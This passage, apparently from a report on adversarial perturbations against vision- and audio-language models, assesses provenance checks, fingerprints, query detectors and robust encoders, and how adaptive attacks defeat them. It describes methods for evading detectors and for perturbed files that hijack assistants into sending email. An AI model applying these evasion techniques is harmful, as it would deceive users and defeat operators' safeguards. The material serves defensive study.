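A match means that the upload looks like a picture on the service's list. This is true of a perturbed copy, which a person would also see as the same picture. After a match, the service could avoid the perturbation by giving the model its own stored copy instead of the upload. That might work for famous news photographs or a manufacturer's catalogue pictures, but not for a new photograph of a mushroom. A service that does not substitute its own copy may well wrongly conclude that the upload is safe, because it appears to be a known harmless picture.

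Microsoft staff reviewed ways to authenticate media in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that fingerprinting can't deliver high-confidence validation and is costly to run at scale, but remains valuable for manual forensics. For example, an investigator with a suspect file could use a fingerprint to find the unaltered original, then compare the two pixel by pixel.

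### Audio fingerprints

Audio fingerprints are the equivalent of perceptual hashes for recordings, and music-recognition apps use them to identify a song in a noisy bar. Some fingerprints store the strongest peaks in the sound's spectrum and the time between them. Others divide the spectrum into bands and record how the difference in energy between neighbouring bands changes from one moment to the next, much as dHash compares neighbouring cells.

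A perturbation 30 decibels below the recording has about 1/32 of its amplitude. If its energy is spread over the frequencies in the same way as the recording's, it changes the level of a strong peak by at most about 0.3 decibels:

20 × log₁₀ (1 + 1/32) ≈ 0.27

The peaks that the fingerprint uses stay in place, so the altered recording should still match. But an audio-language model responds to finer detail that the fingerprint leaves out.

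This figure understates how much AudioHijack's echo changes a recording. But an audio fingerprint designed for use in bars has to tolerate real echoes, so it would probably tolerate AudioHijack's too.

Fingerprint databases mostly contain published music, so they have no reference for what an attacker says in an online meeting or a voice message. Fingerprinting is more promising for a popular podcast, because the publisher has the original and could let services check copies against it.

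### Provenance signatures

A provenance signature is a signed record of a file's origin and edits. The signer's software computes a cryptographic hash of the file, adds it to the record and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this record for this file.

The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Version 2.3 of the specification is dated January 2026 (C2PA, 2026). Version 2.4 followed in April, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), and was still the latest in Fastly's blog post *AI Content Provenance is Gaining Momentum*. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) cites the standard as ISO/DIS 22144,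 a draft international standard.

C2PA calls the signed record a manifest, or a Content Credential when it addresses the public. The manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the camera used or the edits made. A claim lists the assertions, and the signature covers the claim. Every manifest must include a list of actions and a "hard binding", a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to the file (C2PA, 2025). It may also include a "soft binding", which is a perceptual fingerprint or an invisible watermark. If a website strips the manifest from a picture, the soft binding can help somebody find the manifest in a database.

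A validator can verify that the manifest is well formed and unchanged, that it belongs to the file, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. It can't verify that the manifest's assertions are true, and C2PA says so explicitly. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* gives the example of a manifest that claims human authorship, which can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model generated the pixels.

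A dishonest seller can therefore obtain a valid credential for a perturbed photograph without lying. Suppose the seller perturbs a picture of a cheap watch, then opens it in an editing program that supports C2PA and exports it. The program hashes the picture, records that somebody opened and exported it, and signs the record. When the shop's validator hashes the picture again, the result matches because the file hasn't changed since it was signed. According to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, C2PA doesn't prove that nothing happened before the first signature.

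In the fraud that Zhang and colleagues describe, the seller's picture has to look like a "routine submission" to an auditor who may inspect it later. A valid credential would make the picture look more routine, but it could also help the auditor trace the seller, because some programs can include in it the verified identity of the person who exported the file.

A complete and accurate list of edits might not reveal the problem either. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where a picture was edited, along with thumbnails of the pictures used to make it. This would expose a face pasted into a crowd. With a perturbation, however, the marked region would usually cover the whole picture, and the thumbnails from before and after the edit would look the same.

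A soft-binding fingerprint that survives small changes to an image will also survive most perturbations, so a validator could match a perturbed copy of a news photograph to the original's genuine credential. Comparing the hard binding would reveal a mismatch, but a website can cause the same mismatch just by recompressing the picture.

### How far can a valid signature be trusted?

Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that C2PA's specifications don't achieve their claimed security goals, in what they describe as its first comprehensive independent security analysis. Their finding about stolen or misused keys is the most relevant to perturbed pictures. Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image, so the credential identified it as a photograph from that camera. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still reported the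 signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. An attacker with the same access could sign a perturbed picture as an untouched photograph.

Authentic files can also fail validation. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. The analysis attributes such failures partly to expired certificates.

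Golaszewski and colleagues also found that the signature doesn't have to cover the whole file. They changed the location recorded in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph without invalidating its signature, because the phone leaves that part of the file out of the hash. This matters less for perturbations because the change was to metadata, not pixels.

C2PA had answered some of these concerns in 2025. It recommends that software record a certificate's status in the manifest, and it allows people to add trusted timestamps later so that a credential can outlast its certificate. The dispute is partly over whether such measures should be required. To protect users' privacy, C2PA doesn't require validators to check for revoked certificates, but Golaszewski and colleagues argue that no security goal can hold without that check. C2PA also presents its product certification as an assurance of secure implementation,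 while critics describe it as largely self-reported. C2PA adopted some of the critics' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, but they say that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

### Signing at the moment of capture

Integrity checks are more useful when a picture is first signed before anyone can perturb it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a camera design in which the sensor sends encrypted image data to a secure enclave, an isolated part of the processor. The enclave processes the picture, computes a hash of the final pixels and signs the result. The manifest records that the picture was protected in this way. If an attacker perturbs the file afterwards, the hash no longer matches, and they can't produce a new camera signature without the camera's key.

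Camera makers already sell products that sign files at capture. Canon planned to launch an image verification system for news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in May 2026, initially for two of its cameras, according to Digital Camera World's *Canon rolls out C2PA-compliant image verification for professional newsrooms*. Canon says its technical tests with Reuters showed that the cameras produced the signed data reliably. Young and colleagues argue that secure enclaves are essential, and that an ordinary offline camera can't support high-confidence results. Since version 2.3, C2PA's certification programme has defined security levels for signing certificates, so a validator can distinguish a well-protected camera from a less protected one.

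A camera that signs its photos will also sign a photo of a screen showing a perturbed picture. The perturbation would then have to survive being displayed and photographed, which should be harder than surviving an upload. Some Sony cameras also record depth, which can help distinguish a real scene from a flat screen.

The larger limitation is that most pictures online have no capture signature. According to TV Technology, newsrooms don't treat unsigned footage as suspicious, and doing so would be impractical. An unsigned photograph of a death cap doesn't stand out on a social network, because nearly everything else there is unsigned too. A business that controls how pictures reach it can require signatures. For example, an insurer could have customers photograph damage with a signing app, and a shop could require the same of its sellers.

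### Proofs of permitted edits

News organisations crop, resize and compress almost every photograph before publication, and after any of these edits the file no longer matches the camera's hash. The editing program can sign the edited file, but the reader must then trust the program. A cryptographic proof can make that trust unnecessary.

The person who edits the picture proves that they know an original x and a signature s for which two things hold:

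s is a valid camera signature on x

y = T(x), where y is the published picture and T is an edit on the permitted list

The proof doesn't reveal the original picture x, which is why cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof. A newspaper can therefore crop a bystander out of a picture and still prove where the rest came from. If somebody adds a perturbation δ to the edited picture T(x), the result is T(x) + δ. Nobody can make a valid proof for that picture unless a permitted edit happens to produce exactly the same one.

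VerITAS, which Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh presented in 2025, produces proofs for C2PA-signed photographs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that these proofs cover edits such as cropping and resizing and fit into the C2PA standard, so a photograph's provenance can still be verified after the edit.

The proofs take a lot of computation to produce but are quick to check. *ZK-IMG* (2022), an earlier system, needed 82 seconds to prove its most demanding edit and 8.1 milliseconds to verify it. Peak memory use across its edits reached 15.7 gigabytes. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) says that VerITAS can handle large images but needs too much computing power and bandwidth. The paper proposes a lighter kind of signature that stays valid when somebody crops the picture but does not cover scaling, compression or blurring.

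How much protection a proof gives also depends on its list of permitted edits. An attacker who can only crop a picture chooses just four numbers, the positions of the edges, whereas one who can perturb an 896 × 896 picture chooses about 2.4 million. Some crops may still mislead a model, but the attacker has far less control. A list that allowed free retouching would also allow adversarial perturbations. A similar system for sound would have to exclude freely chosen filters, because the echo used in AudioHijack is such a filter.

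Zhang and colleagues mention VerITAS and similar work as a hypothetical solution to image authenticity problems. "Hypothetical" seems right for social networks, where a service that treated a missing proof as suspicious would have to reject or distrust nearly everything people post. For pictures from a news agency or a company's own cameras, the main obstacles are cost and adoption.

### The file that was checked and the picture the model receives

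Every check so far applies to a file, but the model often receives a resized picture or a resampled recording instead. A resized picture usually looks like the original, but security researchers published warnings between 2019 and 2025 that an image can show one thing at full size and something else after resizing. The model may then correctly read a picture that nobody has inspected. The uploaded file's hash and signature are still valid, because the picture changes only after the check.

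A service can close this gap by also checking the resized picture. It could show users the version the model received, or compute a perceptual hash of each version and check for a large distance between the hashes. Neither measure would expose an ordinary perturbation, which looks harmless at either size.

Resizing a picture before the check causes a second problem. Many websites shrink pictures to make pages load faster, and Fastly warns that this can strip or invalidate a credential. Its service removes embedded metadata by default but can pass C2PA data through and add a signed record of its changes. The new signature covers the smaller picture, so anyone who relies on it has to trust Fastly as well as the photographer.

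### Comparing successive queries

Some attackers who don't have a model's weights find a perturbation by trial and error. They send a picture, read the answer, change the picture slightly and send it again, sometimes thousands of times. The series looks suspicious even though no single picture does, because few ordinary users send so many near-copies.

*Blacklight* (2020) uses this to detect attacks. It computes a fingerprint of each incoming picture and compares it with those of earlier pictures. In tests on image classifiers, it often detected an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack would have needed several thousand to succeed. The tests also included simulated attackers who learned the exact gradient from every query and therefore needed far fewer queries. Blacklight detected 100% of these attacks when they were modeled on a method by Carlini and Wagner, and 81% when they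 were modeled on projected gradient descent.

Those are the developers' own figures. Later critics have questioned whether such detectors work against attackers who understand the detection method and adapt their queries.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the death cap picture, because the researchers ran the thousands of trial steps on their own computers and sent Grok only the finished file. If an attacker first tested ten versions of a photograph on the service, it might notice the near-copies, provided it compared queries across accounts. But ordinary users also send the same picture more than once, to ask another question or try a different crop, and thousands of people may upload the same popular image on one day.

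Attackers can also use trial and error against the checks themselves. Young and colleagues warn that a public watermark detector lets attackers keep altering a file until they get the result they want. They recommend adding safeguards before making such a detector public. The same caution would apply to a public detector of perturbations.

| Check | What it establishes | Result on a perturbed file | When it helps |
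|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic hash | Whether two files are identical | No match with the original | The checker has the exact original, and copies normally reach it unchanged |
| Format validation | Whether the file follows the rules of its format | Pass | Only against damaged or malformed files |
| Malware scan | Whether the file contains known malicious code or suspicious structures | Pass | Only against malicious code |
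| Perceptual hash or audio fingerprint | Whether the file looks or sounds like a known one | Probably a match with the original, if it is on the list | The service gives the model its stored original instead of the upload |
| Provenance signature | Who signed the file, what they stated and whether the signed parts have changed since | Valid if the signature came after the perturbation, invalid if it came before | A secure camera signed the picture at capture, and the service requires that signature |
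| Proof of permitted edits | Whether the picture comes from a signed original through permitted edits alone | No valid proof | The permitted list is narrow, and the service requires a proof |
| Comparison of successive queries | Whether someone is sending many near-copies | Nothing unusual if the attacker made the file on a surrogate | The attacker searches by trial on the service itself |

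## Tests of defences

An adaptive attack is designed to get round a specific defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. A defence tested only against older attacks may succeed simply because they weren't designed to beat it, so its success rate is weak evidence of how it would do against a determined attacker. Researchers learned this from many defences that looked strong when published and then failed.

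### How earlier defences failed

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors designed to tell perturbed pictures from ordinary ones. One was a classifier of handwritten digits, retrained with an extra class for "perturbed". It caught 98.5% of perturbed digits when the attacker did not try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained classifier directly, treating "perturbed" as one more label to avoid. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger.

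Another detector was a separate network. Carlini and Wagner combined its output with the classifier's into a single set of scores, in which "perturbed" scored highest whenever the detector flagged an input. An attack that gave the chosen label the highest score therefore fooled both networks at once, and it also succeeded every time. Of the ten detectors, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

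False alarms were a problem even without an adaptive attack. On small colour photographs, the two detectors described above had to flag 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of perturbed ones. If one upload in 1,000 were perturbed, a service would get about 570 false alarms for each perturbed picture it caught.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which left the underlying weakness in place.

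JPEG compression, like the codebooks in some audio models, rounds values, so its gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues compressed the picture as usual when computing the model's answer. But because compression barely changes how the picture looks, they calculated the gradient as if compression had left it unchanged. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack.

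Other defences change the picture at random before the model receives it, so a gradient computed for one random version may not work for the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random versions, a method called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on one defence whose designers had dismissed it as computationally impossible.

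| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser coding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Compression and similar changes (best version) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

They completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more, whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. An adaptive test by the designer is therefore a minimum requirement, and a defence is more convincing when outsiders have also tried and failed to break it.

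Evaluators can spot some signs of a weak test without designing a new attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attack should succeed much more often with a much larger perturbation budget, and always with an unlimited one. If it doesn't, the attack is probably working badly. An attack that uses the model's gradients should also do better than one that doesn't.

### Encoders trained on perturbed pictures

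One of the few defences that survived the 2018 tests was adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway:

choose the weights that minimise the average of [ the largest loss any δ within ε can cause ]

Adversarial training attacks the network's training images, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent, and then trains the network on the results in the ordinary way. Aleksander Mądry's group trained a network like this on small photographs, and it still classified 47% correctly when an attack could change each pixel value by up to about 8/255 of its range. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the group's claimed accuracy.

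For vision-language models, developers can apply the idea to the encoder alone. The best-known example is FARE, which Christian Schlarmann's group introduced in 2024 in a paper titled *Robust CLIP*. It retrains CLIP so that a perturbed picture's embedding stays close to the one the original CLIP gave the unperturbed picture:

minimise the largest value of ‖ E_new(x + δ) − E_original(x) ‖²

A developer can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the language model, because the embeddings stay similar. TeCoA, an older method, instead trains the encoder to match perturbed pictures with the right text.

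Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) say in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that keeping the old embeddings also limits how robust the encoder can become. They put several encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and attacked the whole model with full access. The encoders contain no random or hidden steps, so an attack that follows their gradients already targets the defence.

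The next table gives average results at 8/255. CIDEr scores measure how well captions match those written by people, and can exceed 100. The stronger attack tries several correct captions or answers as starting points, then retries the pictures on which it failed.

| Encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: simple attack | Captions: stronger attack | Questions right: clean | Questions right: stronger attack |
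|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the rest of LLaVA also trained on attacks | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder, but its developers trained it from the start on perturbed pictures and captions from the web. FARE adjusts an already trained CLIP using a much smaller set of photographs. AdvXLCLIP-L is much more robust than FARE and also loses less performance on ordinary pictures. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on pictures paired with text matters, because an encoder trained against attacks only on labelled photographs did worse than FARE.

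The FARE encoder's caption score falls from 39.0 under a simple attack to 13.0 under an improved one, so reporting only the simple attack would have made the encoder look three times as robust.

Training the rest of the model on attacks helped only when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP, it cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under attack near zero. The drop in clean performance in the table's last row may also be larger than it appears. Malik and colleagues report a clean caption score of 92.1, but their scores for the two caption collections, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8.

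Accuracy on ordinary pictures falls more for some tasks than for others. With FARE, it fell from 56.3% to 52.4% on general-knowledge questions, but from 42.9% to 31.0% on questions that require reading text in a picture. This makes FARE poorly suited to photographs of medicine boxes and news articles, where printed words often defeat an attack. With AdvXLCLIP-L, accuracy on the text-reading questions was 39.0%. FARE also made LLaVA worse at detecting whether an object is present in an ordinary picture.

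Later adjustments to CLIP have brought smaller gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports a method that beats FARE at 8/255 by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 points on questions, much less than the gap between FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L in the tests by Malik and colleagues.

Unlike most of the alternatives, a robust encoder adds no computation to each answer, but training it takes a lot of computation. A training step that includes a three-step attack needs roughly four forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

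Even the best version answered only 30% of questions correctly under the stronger attack, against about 50% without it. That attack relied on full access, which an attacker on a closed service wouldn't have, so the encoder would probably do better there. However, most of the transfer results described earlier used a budget of 16/255, twice the largest budget in these tests.

Nafez and colleagues found that a similar method in speech recognition considerably reduced the damage from transferred perturbations, though it too led to somewhat worse performance on ordinary recordings.

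### Cleaning the input

A service can also try to remove the perturbation before the model receives the picture. This is attractive because it works with any existing model.

Compression is the defence that takes the least computation. In *PDA*, Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) tested it on LLaVA-1.5 with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. JPEG compression raised accuracy under attack from 45% to 68% on questions about pictures, and from 25% to 51% on a test of object recognition. Random changes to the picture did slightly better, at 70% and 55%. But the paper describes no attack adapted to either method, and Athalye and colleagues had already shown how to get past both kinds of defence. The figures therefore apply to attackers who don't expect these defences. Websites often compress uploads, so a competent attacker would expect compression.

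The evidence for adding random noise is stronger, at least against some attackers. Malik and colleagues added noise to pictures before passing them to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Under attack at 8/255, the model went from almost no correct output to about the level of the robust encoders, with little loss on ordinary pictures. The improvement remained when the attack averaged its gradient over many noisy copies.

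Their explanation is that noise hardly moves the embedding of an ordinary picture, because CLIP has learned from many similar pictures. A perturbed picture's embedding is less stable, and noise tends to push it back towards the embedding of the original. The average cosine similarity between the two embeddings rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased. For their robust model it was about 0.95 with or without noise, which left little room for improvement.

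Malik and colleagues say that the benefit of noise does not extend to an attacker who has full access and adapts completely to the defence. They recommend noise only where the attacker doesn't know how the service processes pictures. It may also work less well against perturbations made to transfer between models. M-Attack's perturbations, for example, already have to survive random crops, and they contain recognisable parts of the target that a little noise wouldn't hide.

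A more ambitious method rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise step by step. The service adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the generator to turn the result back into a plausible photograph. The amount of noise is hard to choose, because some of the perturbation survives if there is too little, while too much forces the generator to invent details, and it might change the letters on a medicine box or the gills of a mushroom.

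The cleaning method in the 2018 tests worked on the same principle as diffusion cleaning but used an earlier type of generator. Its designers thought nobody could usefully compute a gradient through so many steps. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient instead and reduced accuracy to 9%. Diffusion cleaning also runs in many steps, so a test of it should include an attack on the cleaner and the model together.

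### Asking several questions about one picture

Xu and colleagues propose PDA, a defence that changes the user's question rather than the image. A language model rewrites the question in five ways and divides each version into three simpler questions. For "Which is more prominent, the jeans or the T-shirt?", the simpler questions might be "What covers the upper body?", "What material is visible?" and "Which garment is nearer the centre?" The vision-language model answers all 15 questions. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five results decides the final answer.

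An attack computed for one question may not control the answers to others, and the CrossVLAD tests described earlier give some support for this. These are the results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model at 2/255.

| Defence | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked | Objects: clean | Objects: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| TeCoA encoder | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
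| FARE encoder | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

On these figures, PDA matches or beats the robust encoders without training and without losing accuracy on unattacked pictures. It improves object recognition on those pictures by 13 points, so some of its gain under attack probably comes from asking better questions rather than from countering the perturbation.

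Xu and colleagues tried adaptive attacks that averaged the gradient over many rewordings of the question, many ways of dividing it into simpler questions, or both. Accuracy fell by at most five points. With perturbations of up to 8/255, PDA still answered 72% of the questions correctly.

However, several details suggest that the attacks were weak. Accuracy without any defence fell only from 45% to 39% when the perturbation budget rose fourfold, and such a small drop is one of the warning signs above. Malik and colleagues' stronger attack, at 8/255, reduced the accuracy of a LLaVA model of the same size to zero on a sample from the same collection of questions. The adaptive attack that averaged over both sources of randomness also did less damage on these questions than the one that averaged over only one, leaving 74% correct instead of 70%, even though it took more of the defence into account.

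A more basic objection is that all 15 questions draw on the same embeddings. If an attack made these embeddings closely match another picture's, the vote would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Attacking the encoder, with the aim of matching every patch to the target, would therefore test the defence better than attacking the answers.

Xu and colleagues come closest to this with AttackVLM, an older method that matches embeddings. Under that attack, PDA raised accuracy from 75% to 79% on questions and from 56% to 61% on objects, but AttackVLM had done little damage in the first place. In tests on closed models, with perturbations computed on LLaVA, PDA raised GPT-5's accuracy on questions from 81% to 90% and Claude's from 82% to 88%. Without the models' accuracy on unperturbed pictures, we can't tell how much of these gains came from resisting the attack.

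The full method took 15.5 seconds per picture on the larger LLaVA model, compared with 4.5 seconds without it. A version that only rewords the question and takes a vote took 5.5 seconds. It raised object recognition under attack from 26.8% to 57.0% on the smaller LLaVA, but only from 25.8% to 31.4% on InternVL3. Using more than five rewordings did not consistently help.

### Certified smoothing

All the defences above could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Certified smoothing avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard result for random noise in 2019.

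The service makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer has probability p₁ on a noisy copy and the runner-up has probability p₂, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the result:

R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28.

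The proof works because moving the picture slightly leaves most of the new cloud of noisy copies overlapping with the old one, so the model's answers can't change much. Moving the picture by a distance d can lower the top answer's position on the bell curve by at most d/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1:

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

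A change of 8/255, or 8 brightness steps, to all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture has an L2 norm of 12.2, about 38 times the guaranteed radius. To stay within the guarantee, an attacker could change only about 104 values by the full 8 steps, or all of them by about a fifth of a step, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

Stronger noise increases the radius, but σ would have to be 9.5 to reach 12.2 with the same probabilities. The noise would then be far stronger than the picture itself, and no model would give the right answer 90% of the time. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all gave the same answer, the radius would be only about 0.95 at a confidence of 99.9%.

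At 4.5 seconds per answer, processing 1,000 of those copies would take 75 minutes on one machine, and 100,000 would take more than five days. The standard guarantee covers a choice between fixed answers, such as "edible" or "poisonous", and would need further work to cover a freely written reply.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable around the picture the service received. If an attacker had already changed a picture of a death cap by a distance of 12.2, the service could correctly certify that every picture within 0.32 of the altered picture gets the answer "oyster mushroom". The guarantee protects against changes smaller than the certified radius, and the attacks described here make much larger changes.

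### Does more reasoning help?

In 2025 Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that attacks on the company's reasoning models generally succeeded less often when the models used more computation to answer, with important exceptions. Extra computation seems to help less against perturbed images, since the transfer tests on Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 showed almost no benefit.

Xu and colleagues obtained a more mixed result with LLaVA at 2/255. LLaVA-CoT, which reasons step by step, raised accuracy under attack from 45% to 51% on questions and from 25% to 53% on objects. The gain on objects may just mean that LLaVA-CoT is better at recognising them, since there are no figures for it on unperturbed pictures. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one added four points on questions and seven on objects.

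The difference between the tasks could also reflect how much information about the original image remains in the embeddings. After an untargeted attack with a small perturbation budget, enough may remain for the model to recover through careful reasoning. A strong targeted attack adds false content that is consistent, which leaves fewer contradictions for the model to detect.

Warning the model about perturbed inputs also gives limited protection. An earlier study found that changing the prompt made models more robust. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with their stronger attack, using prompts that said the picture might be, or certainly was, perturbed. The prompts made very little difference with ordinary CLIP but helped somewhat more with robust encoders. A warning also did little against most of AudioHijack's goals.

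Reasoning should help more when it leads the model to new evidence. A model that has misidentified a face can correct the mistake by searching for the news article's headline, as happened in one of the Zurich tests. When a model is asked to identify a mushroom, the picture may be the only evidence it has.

### Safeguards around the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that services shouldn't present these models' answers as authoritative until the models' vision is robust. Operators can also reduce the harm from a misread file without making the model better at reading it. The evidence for such measures comes mostly from tests designed for other purposes.

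The simplest defence is to have the assistant state what it sees before it answers, since long replies have sometimes revealed that the model misread the image. This works best when the user already knows what is in the picture. Someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible often can't identify it, so a mistaken "these are oyster mushrooms" would only reassure them. The defence makes answers slightly longer, and how often users would notice a mismatch has not yet been measured.

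A service could also have a second model check the statement, but that model may misread the same picture. In the agent experiments by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o sometimes did this when it wrote its own captions. Two models with unrelated encoders would be harder to mislead together, though the transfer results suggest that encoders that look unrelated often make the same mistakes.

Checking printed text separately is more promising for products and documents. A text-recognition program could read "Roaccutane" from the box, and the service could compare that name with the one the model gave. An attacker would then have to mislead both the program and the model, and the medicine-box tests suggest that printed names are already difficult to override. The check would also make up for some of the reading ability that robust encoders lose.

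This defence is still a proposal, and its false-alarm rate would need to be measured. A careless comparison would flag a correct answer that called Tylenol "paracetamol". At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a service that handles a million product photographs a day would flag 20,000 legitimate ones. The service could then ask for another photograph, which would take the user a few seconds and might also defeat the attack, since the new picture would come from the user's own camera.

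There is some evidence that assistants that can take actions are safer when they ask the user to confirm first. The calendar attack by Chen and colleagues worked least often on the model that tended to ask. However, nobody tested the same model with and without the confirmation step, so other differences between the models could explain part of that result.

If the hijacked model writes the request for the user's approval, it could describe the email as a routine meeting summary, so the service's own software should show the real recipient and contents. People also stop reading requests that appear too often. A service could reserve them for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying or sending data to a new address.

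Limits on what a file can trigger work even if the user misses the attack and the model misreads the file. An assistant doesn't need to send email while it transcribes a meeting. If the service switches off the email tool during transcription, a perturbed recording can still make the model write the command to send an email, but no email goes out. A similar limit could stop an agent from buying anything the user hasn't chosen from a list. These limits rely on software permissions, so they also hold against attacks nobody has invented yet, provided the software enforces them correctly.

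They do remove useful features. A user might well want to photograph a concert poster and have the date added to their calendar, or tell an assistant during a meeting to email the notes. An operator could allow the calendar entry, since a false one is easy to delete, and require confirmation before the email is sent.

Limiting tools would not help in the mushroom case, where the harm comes from the answer itself. A service could instead refuse to judge from a photograph alone whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. Refusals to name people gave only partial protection in the Zurich tests, so this rule would need testing with many wordings. It would also withhold correct answers from everyone who sent an unaltered photograph.
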